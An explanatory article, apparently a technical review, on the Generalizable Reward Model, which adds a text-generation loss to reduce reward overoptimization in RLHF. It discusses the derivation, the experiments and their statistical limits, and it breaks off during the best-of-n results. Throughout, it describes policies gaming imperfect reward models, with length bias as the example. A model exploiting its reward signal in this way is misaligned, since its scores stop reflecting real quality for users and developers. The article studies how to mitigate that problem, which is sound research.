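# Regularizing a reward model's hidden states to reduce reward overoptimization

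## What is reward overoptimization, and why do reward models fail on unfamiliar text?

Reward overoptimization occurs when a language model's score from a reward model keeps rising during training while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls. The reward model is itself a language model that predicts which responses people would prefer, and developers often train other models to score well with it. Because its predictions are imperfect, training hard enough on the score leads to overoptimization. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

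In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) as one attempt to reduce the problem. They trained the reward model both to score responses and to keep generating text, so that its scores would be more reliable on prompts and responses unlike its training data. Most of the evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

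### From human preferences to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train a reward model on these pairs, called preference data. They then adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training today, alongside supervised fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF handles style and other preferences that are hard to write down as a test.

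*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes reward model data covering about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have matched all of their labels.

Developers build a reward model by making a small change to a language model. A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token of text, and its last layer (the language model head) turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace this layer with a reward head, which turns a hidden state, usually the one at the end of the response, into a single number. The rest of the network starts from its pretrained weights. The reward head typically starts from random weights, as it did in *Learning to summarize from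 human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts. Training then updates the head and the rest of the network together.

The standard training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over the preference data, where $r$ is the reward model's score. The gap between the two scores stands for the log odds that a person prefers the first response. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the implied probability of preferring it is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. A gap of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a gap of 3 gives 0.05, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives 1.31.

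The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The InstructGPT team therefore shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses absent from the preference data, which depend on how the network generalizes.

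### Best-of-n sampling and PPO

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw $n$ responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. No weights change, but the responses that come out follow a different distribution from the ones that went in. Researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over responses from the new policy $\pi$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. It is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n the usual formula is

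$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The literature long treated this as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs: its true KL can never pass $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the $n$ samples. That is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers and a poor one for very short ones.

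Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable, with a limit on how far each update can go. Because many small updates can add up to a large move, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

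A response that is ten times as probable as it was under the starting policy receives a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

### The proxy score and the gold score

That second reason reflects an earlier experiment by the summarization team, who trained policies against one reward model at a range of KL penalties and asked human labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the labelers' preference fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

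Human labels are too expensive for tracing this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to stand in for true human preference. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response that the gold model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

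Plotted against distance from the starting policy, the proxy score keeps climbing. The gold score climbs with it at first, then peaks and declines. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$, a fitted coefficient unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. In the best-of-n case, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ would double the best quality achievable with the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it predicted the results at $n = 60{,}000$.

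Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores. More preference data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on the same data four times had no effect on the gold score, whereas four times as much data raised it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

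In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping: it did not change the gold score reached at any given KL distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend heavily on training settings. They also found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods, though it is reasonable for comparing runs of the same method.

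Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and their main pattern has held up since. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also measured the exact effect of data, which the original work had left open. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each one. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it flattens. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 gives about a third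 of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. Each further gain therefore takes much more data, which is a good reason to look for other ways of improving a reward model.

Neither study can measure the effect of errors in the gold standard, because both treat one model's scores as the truth. Human labelers sometimes choose a response that only looks right, and this design leaves out that source of overoptimization. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes that people would not make, which would make the synthetic curves look better than the real ones.

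### Why unfamiliar text causes trouble

Simple random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score declines. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and noise, so the gold score still rises, but half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that a falling gold score requires either a more unusual kind of noise or another explanation. They expected the main explanation to be out-of-distribution (OOD) failure, meaning errors on prompts or responses unlike those in the training data.

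Optimization routinely produces such responses. A reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimization moves the policy into regions that the training data barely covered, where surface features that used to accompany quality come to dominate the score. Length is the standard example. If longer answers were usually better in the preference data, the reward model can learn that longer is better and apply this rule to answers far longer than any it was trained on. The summarization reward model already favored longer summaries on ordinary text. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

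Any learned reward model would be less reliable on text that its training data barely covers. Training may also make this worse by damaging the features the network learned in pretraining, and GRM is based on this idea. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea by comparing two ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. One is fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and the other is to freeze the network and train only a new head on its features, which for a language model are the hidden states. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on test data like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%), but lower average accuracy on OOD data (59.3% against 66.2%).

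Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but barely changes those of very different inputs. The head adapts to the changed features. On an unfamiliar input, the network therefore applies a head fitted to the new features to features close to the old ones, and the output is wrong. A randomly initialized head makes this worse because it starts far from a good solution, and the features change while it is learning.

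In theory, the damage does not require large, erratic updates in the first steps of training, when the head is still random. Kumar and colleagues proved their result for a simplified two-layer linear network in the limit of infinitely small steps, and they found in experiments that early stopping did not close the gap. Training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything did close it, raising OOD accuracy to 68.9% and keeping accuracy on familiar data at 85.7%.

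All of these experiments were on images. Fine-tuning also did better than the frozen network on the two OOD test sets that most resembled the training data, so the harm from fine-tuning depends on the size of the shift. The theory also assumes that the pretrained features are good for the task. There is little direct evidence on whether any of this carries over to reward models for text. Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary fine-tuned reward model with one whose network was frozen. With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model scored 68.8% and the fine-tuned model 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, an OOD test of judgments about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two were level (67.6% and 67.7%) on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. With 40,000 pairs the fine-tuned model led on both tests, and with 400,000 it led on HHH-Alignment by seven points.

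That result is consistent with feature distortion being a problem of small datasets, but the evidence is limited to one clear difference on one benchmark, and the comparison measures accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, not how the reward model behaves under optimization. The result also rules out freezing as a general cure, because the pretrained features alone predicted preferences too poorly once there was enough data to learn better ones. GRM is a compromise between freezing the hidden states and training them without restriction. It lets them change, but adds a text-generation loss that limits how far they can drift from states the language model head can use.

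## How does GRM work, and does its derivation justify it?

Yang and colleagues posted their paper on June 14, 2024, revised it on October 23, and presented the work at NeurIPS 2024. The first version lists Rui Yang and Yong Lin at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Ruomeng Ding at Georgia Tech, and Huan Zhang and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The final version lists Yang at Illinois and Lin at Princeton.

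The GRM paper gives two reasons to expect the method to work. The first is that a text-generation loss should limit feature distortion. The second is a mathematical derivation that starts from a reward model trained against an adversarial policy and ends with a text-generation loss. The derivation motivates the loss but doesn't prove that GRM resists overoptimization, because its last step removes the dependence between the policy and the reward.

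### One training step

GRM keeps the language model head and adds a reward head, and both take the same hidden states as input. By default, the reward head is a linear layer with 1,024 outputs, followed by a ReLU function that sets negative values to zero and a second linear layer that produces the score. A simpler variant has a single linear layer.

Each step starts with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The reward head's scores for the two responses go into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the language model head's next-token probabilities go into a text-generation loss $L_{\text{reg}}$. The total is

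$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The gradient of each loss passes through its own head and then into the shared network. The text-generation loss therefore does not directly update the reward head's weights, and it can change the scores only by changing the hidden states.

Both losses use the same preference data, so GRM needs no extra text. After training, scoring a response requires only the reward head, and GRM takes about as much compute to run as an ordinary reward model.

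In most of their experiments, Yang and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Two passes over 40,000 preference pairs took about 30 GPU-hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one. LoRA itself limits how far the hidden states can move, so in these runs the text-generation loss added to an existing restriction. They also trained all the weights of one 8-billion-parameter model.

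### Three text-generation losses

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of $L_{\text{reg}}$. The first is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

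Here $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the distribution that the language model head produces, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model before training, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the base model. Training also needs the base model's probabilities, which takes a lot of memory when the model is large.

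The second version drops the reference model to save that memory:

$$L_{\text{DPO-noref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{LM}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This makes the loss sensitive to length. A long response is usually less probable than a short one because it has more tokens. Suppose the log-probability is −150 for the chosen response and −250 for a longer rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is almost zero, and the pair has almost no effect on the hidden states. If the chosen response is the longer one and the two values are swapped, the loss is about 10 and the pair has its full effect. The reference model removes most of this imbalance, because it also assigns long responses low probabilities.

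The third version is a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which uses only the chosen response:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_{\text{LM}}(y_c \mid x)\big).$$

The SFT loss takes the least computation of the three, and Yang and colleagues made it their default after it gave the most stable accuracy. It is also the most direct way to preserve text generation, because it always rises when the chosen response becomes less probable. Both DPO losses depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can reduce them while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a known failure of DPO.

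### How strong is the SFT term?

The default settings are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Even with such a small $\alpha$, the SFT term can contribute noticeably to the loss, because the log-probability of a whole response is a large negative number. For a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −0.75 per token, $\log \pi = -150$, so $\beta \log \pi = -15$ and $-\log \sigma(-15)$ is almost exactly 15. After multiplying by $\alpha$, the SFT term adds 0.15 to the total loss, compared with about 0.69 from an untrained reward head. Once the reward head separates a pair by 3 points, the reward loss for that pair is only 0.05, which is smaller than the SFT term.

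The sigmoid in this loss hardly matters at such values. The gradient of the weighted SFT term with respect to $\log \pi$ has size

$$\alpha\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \log \pi) \approx \alpha\beta = 0.001,$$

because $\sigma(15)$ is practically 1. The default is therefore almost the same as an ordinary SFT loss, $-\log \pi$, with a weight of 0.001. The two differ only for short or very predictable responses: at $\log \pi = -10$, the sigmoid reduces the gradient by about a quarter.

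In an experiment that fits this calculation, Yang and colleagues replaced the default SFT term with the plain $-\log \pi$ and tried two weights. They used a 2-billion-parameter model and either 40,000 or 400,000 training pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on the two OOD tests, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| SFT term | $\alpha$ | HHH, 40,000 pairs | HHH, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs |
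|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.01 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| Plain log | 0.001 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Plain log | 0.005 | 72.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| None (ordinary reward model) | – | 70.3 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 71.2 |

The plain form roughly matches the default at a weight of 0.001, as expected. At 0.005, it loses most of the gain on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs but keeps the gain on MT-Bench.

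Yang and colleagues found that the weight $\alpha$ was the most influential setting. In a separate test of the default form, both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ gave worse OOD accuracy than values in between. At 0.1, the response in the example above would add 1.5 to the loss, more than twice what an untrained reward head contributes. They also found that the variant with a linear reward head works better with a smaller $\alpha$, 0.001.

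This arithmetic takes the formula literally, so a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and its log-probability is a sum over tokens. If an implementation averaged over tokens instead, the gradient on each token in the example would be nearly 400 times smaller. The experiment in the table can't show whether the implementation sums or averages, because averaging would weaken the plain form by a similar factor. Anyone reimplementing GRM should check which it does before copying the default $\alpha$.

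### A similar design from the same spring

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) also put two heads on shared hidden states in *Would I Lie To You?*, which introduced Direct Preference Heads in May 2024, a few weeks before GRM. They added a reward head to a language model with 551 million parameters and trained both heads on preference pairs. They trained the language model head with a version of the DPO loss that allows for some wrong labels, and gave the two heads' losses equal weight. They also penalized the squared distance between the model's weights and their starting values, which restricts drift more directly than a text-generation loss does.

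Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović wanted one model that could write several candidate answers and then pick the best one by its own score. They regularized the hidden states to preserve the model's ability to write, whereas Yang and colleagues did so to improve the scores. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović evaluated their model on language understanding and reasoning tasks and did not use its rewards for reinforcement learning. Their work is a precedent for GRM's architecture, but it provides no evidence about overoptimization.

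### The adversarial derivation

The derivation begins with a different training objective for the reward model:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ L_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta, \pi) \Big\}, \qquad J(\theta,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. $J$ is the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty. The second term is large when some policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can obtain a high score. Among reward models that fit the preference data equally well, this objective favors the one that offers the least to a policy searching for high scores.

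Cen and colleagues' paper and *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, both from May 2024, had already used objectives of this kind to train policies. Yang and colleagues applied the idea to the reward model. In their appendix, they get from the objective to a text-generation loss in four steps.

1. The policy that maximizes $J$ has a known formula: $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. The normalizer $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
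2. Solving that formula for the reward gives $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into $J$ shows that its maximum is the average of $\beta \log Z(x)$ over prompts.
3. Now assume a calibration policy, a fixed source of responses whose average reward is zero. Averaging the equation in step 2 over those responses makes the left side zero, so the maximum of $J$ equals the average of $-\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over them.
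4. Let the chosen responses play the part of the calibration policy. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't change during training, what remains is $-\beta \log \pi^*(y_c \mid x)$, an SFT loss on the chosen responses.

Yang and colleagues also split the reward loss into two parts with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and used step 2 to rewrite the second part in terms of $\pi^*$, which turns it into the DPO loss. With separate weights for each term, the objective becomes

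$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \alpha_{\text{DPO}}\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi^*) + \alpha_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi^*).$$

A small example shows why the SFT term in this objective would help. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The base model gives the chosen one a probability of 0.50, the rejected one 0.49, and a third response, absent from the preference data, 0.01. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reward model score the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 0. If the third response scores 5, the best policy produces it 45% of the time and the chosen response 41% of the time, and the penalty from step 3 is $-\log(0.41/0.50) \approx 0.20$. If the third response scores 0, the best policy produces the chosen response 73% of the time, and the penalty falls to −0.38. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 in both cases, so only the adversarial term pushes the reward model to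 correct the high score.

### Does the argument reach GRM?

As long as $\pi^*$ is the exact best policy, adding the DPO term only changes the weight on the reward loss. If we use step 2 to write the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, $\log Z(x)$ cancels from their difference, so $L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi^*)$ equals $L_{\text{reward}}(\theta)$.

The calibration condition is less worrying than it seems. It requires the chosen responses to have an average reward of zero, and nothing in GRM's training enforces that, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. The maximum of $J$ does depend on such a constant, so without the condition, training could reduce the adversarial term without limit by lowering all the scores equally. Cen and colleagues imposed the condition to prevent this. They could then drop it because they trained the policy directly, and every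 policy corresponds to some reward function that satisfies the condition. That reasoning doesn't apply to Yang and colleagues' method, which trains the reward model.

A simple repair is to penalize the maximum of $J$ minus the average reward of the chosen responses, instead of the maximum of $J$ alone. A constant added to all the scores then cancels, and step 2 gives the same SFT term with no condition on the average. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* subtracts the reward of a baseline policy in this way. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise restates the method of Cen and colleagues with a value that measures improvement over the calibration policy and is unaffected by shifts in the reward.

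The serious gap comes after the derivation, when Yang and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ with the distribution produced by the language model head. In the derivation, $\pi^*$ and the reward model are two descriptions of the same function, so making the chosen response more probable under $\pi^*$ means lowering the scores of other responses relative to it. The language model head has its own weights, so the reward head could be altered to give a nonsensical response an enormous score without changing the text-generation loss. In the example, moving the third response's score from 0 to 5 in this way would leave both of GRM's losses unchanged. GRM therefore has no term that directly penalizes high scores on responses outside the data, and any protection has to come through the hidden states.

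Yang and colleagues made the replacement because an objective that kept only the reward model would need $Z(x)$, which they considered too inefficient to compute over the distribution of responses. Sampling can estimate the sum, but it may miss rare responses that contribute much of it. In the example with the high score, the third response contributes 45% of $Z$, yet 20 samples from the base model would miss it 82% of the time. Yang and colleagues argued that shared hidden states retain some of the connection between reward and policy with much less computation. They described the derivation as a motivation, and their conference slides listed the adversarial reading under "other interpretation aspects", after the argument about pretrained features.

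They also suggested that SFT regularization may work better than DPO regularization because the SFT loss comes from the adversarial term. That explanation is weak once a separate head has replaced $\pi^*$, because neither loss then limits the reward a policy can get. A simpler explanation is that the SFT loss trains the model to generate text, while the DPO losses only train it to prefer one response to another.

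Two of their additional experiments bear on which justification is better. In the first, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model without a language model head, using a simplified version of the adversarial objective that leaves out $Z$ and pushes up the scores of chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs it was no better overall than an ordinary reward model, and with 400,000 it raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 73.4% to 75.0% but lowered MT-Bench from 71.2% to 70.7%. This is poor evidence against the adversarial idea, because $Z$ penalizes high scores on all other responses. Without it, the model can reduce the extra term just by adding a constant to every score.

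The second experiment, which is more informative, kept GRM's two heads but trained the language model head on general pretraining text, such as web pages, books and scientific papers, instead of the chosen responses. The derivation gives no reason for this to work. With 400,000 pairs it still did about as well as standard GRM, scoring 79.2% against 79.8% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% against 73.4% on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs the two were level on MT-Bench, but on HHH-Alignment the pretraining text gave only half of GRM's improvement over the ordinary reward model. Preserving the ability to generate text therefore seems to account for most of the benefit when preference data is plentiful. When it is scarce, the chosen responses provide an additional benefit, perhaps because they resemble the text that the reward model has to judge.

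Some evidence also suggests that the improvement is in the hidden states and not in GRM's larger reward head. A model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face describes a reward model made by freezing the network of the 8-billion-parameter GRM and training a new linear reward head on it from random weights. This model scored 86.1 on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward model accuracy, compared with 84.7 for an earlier Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The frozen network had already learned from preference data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the text-generation loss, but it shows that a single linear layer can recover accurate scores from GRM's hidden states.

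## What did the experiments find, and do they hold up?

Yang and colleagues measured GRM's accuracy on fixed pairs of responses and optimized policies against it to see how the gold score changed. GRM did better than ordinary reward models on both measures. The accuracy results are strongest when preference data is scarce, and most of the optimization results depend on a single gold model.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs

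The main training data came from Unified-Feedback, one of the largest public collections of preference data. Yang and colleagues drew subsets of 400,000 and 40,000 pairs and used LoRA to train reward models from two open models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They measured in-distribution accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection, and OOD accuracy on HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench. The ordinary reward models used the same base models and data, with a linear reward head and only the Bradley-Terry loss.

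The table gives accuracy in percent for GRM with the SFT loss. The RewardBench rows use GRM's linear reward head and the other rows use its default head.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary, 40,000 pairs | GRM, 40,000 pairs | Ordinary, 400,000 pairs | GRM, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2B | 68.8 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | Gemma 2B | 70.3 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
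| MT-Bench | Gemma 2B | 69.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench | Gemma 2B | 64.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| RewardBench | Mistral 7B | 68.2 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 79.5 |

GRM led in every comparison, and for Gemma 2B its lead was larger on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench than on data similar to its training data. In all four out-of-distribution comparisons, GRM trained on 40,000 preference pairs beat the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000.

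The largest gains for Gemma 2B are on HHH-Alignment, a very small test. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports about fifty comparisons for each of its four categories, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) counts 221 pairs in total. The gain from 73.4% to 79.8% is therefore about 14 pairs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference would have a 95% margin of about plus or minus 8 points, which is larger than the 6.4-point gain.

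That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models scored the same pairs and probably got many of the same ones wrong. The margin of error depends on how often one model was right and the other wrong, which Yang and colleagues did not report. If the models differed in this way on 15% of the pairs, the margin would be about 5 points, and the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 11 points. This range excludes variation between training runs, which could be large. When trained on 40,000 pairs, GRM scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment with the SFT loss but only 71.6% with the DPO loss, barely above the ordinary model.

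The larger tests give firmer evidence. *APLOT* (2025), a later paper on reward modeling, reports that MT-Bench has about 3,300 pairs. Even if we treat the models' errors as independent, GRM's gain with 40,000 training pairs is about 3.5 standard errors on both MT-Bench and Unified-Feedback. With 400,000 training pairs, the gain falls to about 2 on MT-Bench and 1.6 on Unified-Feedback. The MT-Bench pairs also reuse the same questions, so they provide less information than 3,300 unrelated pairs would.

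### Where the RewardBench gains come from

The biggest improvement in the table is Mistral 7B's rise from 68.2% to 78.3% on RewardBench. The score is an average over four sections, and about 6 of the 10 points come from Reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Accuracy on Chat Hard, a section of trick questions and subtly wrong answers, rose only from 50.7% to 52.4%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

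Reasoning scores also varied widely among the ordinary reward models. Yang and colleagues tried two standard changes to the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data. Label smoothing, which assumes each label has a small chance of being wrong, raised Mistral's Reasoning score to 79.7%. A margin loss, which requires a larger score gap when raters saw a larger difference in quality, lowered it to 43.6%, worse than guessing. The section's design may explain these swings. Lambert and colleagues built the math half by pairing reference solutions with incorrect solutions from a language model, so a reward model could score very well or very badly by responding to writing style. GRM's improvement on Reasoning may therefore come partly from favoring a different style. However, GRM improved accuracy on all four sections, while label smoothing reduced it on Safety.

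The choice of reward head also affects the results. The Gemma 2B GRM trained on 40,000 pairs scored 69.5% on RewardBench with one head but 66.8% with the default, reducing its gain over the ordinary model from 5.0 points to 2.3. For Mistral 7B with the same amount of data, the two heads performed equally well, and all four versions of GRM that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 77.8% and 78.6%. This consistency makes the Mistral result more convincing than a single score would.

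In the largest experiment, the researchers trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for one pass over a dataset of about 700,000 pairs. The regularized model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and data. The ordinary model came from an earlier project, so differences in training settings could account for some of the gap. The reasoning score again improved most, from 86.4% to 92.3%.

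### Do the results support the explanation?

Two results add to the evidence that GRM's gains don't come from its larger default reward head. In the sweep over $\alpha$, setting the weight to zero kept the larger head but gave lower OOD accuracy than a moderate weight. In the table's RewardBench rows, GRM and the baseline both use linear heads, and GRM still leads. However, the sweep used HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, so if it influenced the choice of the default weight, GRM's scores on those two tests are slightly too favorable.

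With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen model beat the fine-tuned one on HHH-Alignment, so this experiment is the best test of whether GRM combines the advantages of both. GRM scored 71.9% on HHH-Alignment, about 3 points above the better of the two, and 69.8% on MT-Bench, about 2 points above. On in-distribution data it scored 69.0%, against 62.2% for the frozen model and 66.1% for the fine-tuned one. GRM therefore learned more about preferences than a frozen network could, without losing accuracy on unfamiliar data.

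GRM's success with general pretraining text, at least when preference data was plentiful, fits the same explanation. "Positive regularization", the simplified adversarial objective with no language model head, also fell short of GRM on RewardBench. With Gemma 2B and 400,000 preference pairs, it scored 69.8%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model and 71.5% for GRM. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 63.2%, below both the ordinary model (64.5%) and GRM (69.5%).

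All of these tests are indirect. Yang and colleagues did not report how far the hidden states moved from the base model's, with or without the text-generation loss, so the feature-distortion account is still an inference from accuracy. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* instead attributes overoptimization mainly to excessive variation in the norms (lengths) of the hidden-state vectors. A text-generation loss might also reduce that variation, in which case GRM could work even if preserving pretrained features were unimportant. Measuring both the movement of the hidden states and the variation in their norms, in models trained with and without the loss, would help separate the two explanations.

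### Best-of-n sampling and PPO

Yang and colleagues used the proxy-and-gold design of Gao and colleagues to test how GRM behaves under optimization. They labeled 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with a gold model and trained proxy models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on them. The policy was Gemma 2B throughout.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to about 5, with scores shifted so that every curve starts at zero. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the responses selected by GRM had an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The ordinary model's gold score also declined above a KL of 4, or roughly 150 responses per prompt, even as its proxy score kept rising. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 1.5 points corresponds to an 82% chance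 of being preferred to a typical unselected response, and a lead of 0.5 points to a 62% chance. These percentages are rough because they are based on average scores, which hide differences between prompts.

GRM's gold score was still rising at 405 responses. It may peak later, since Gao and colleagues sampled as many as 60,000.

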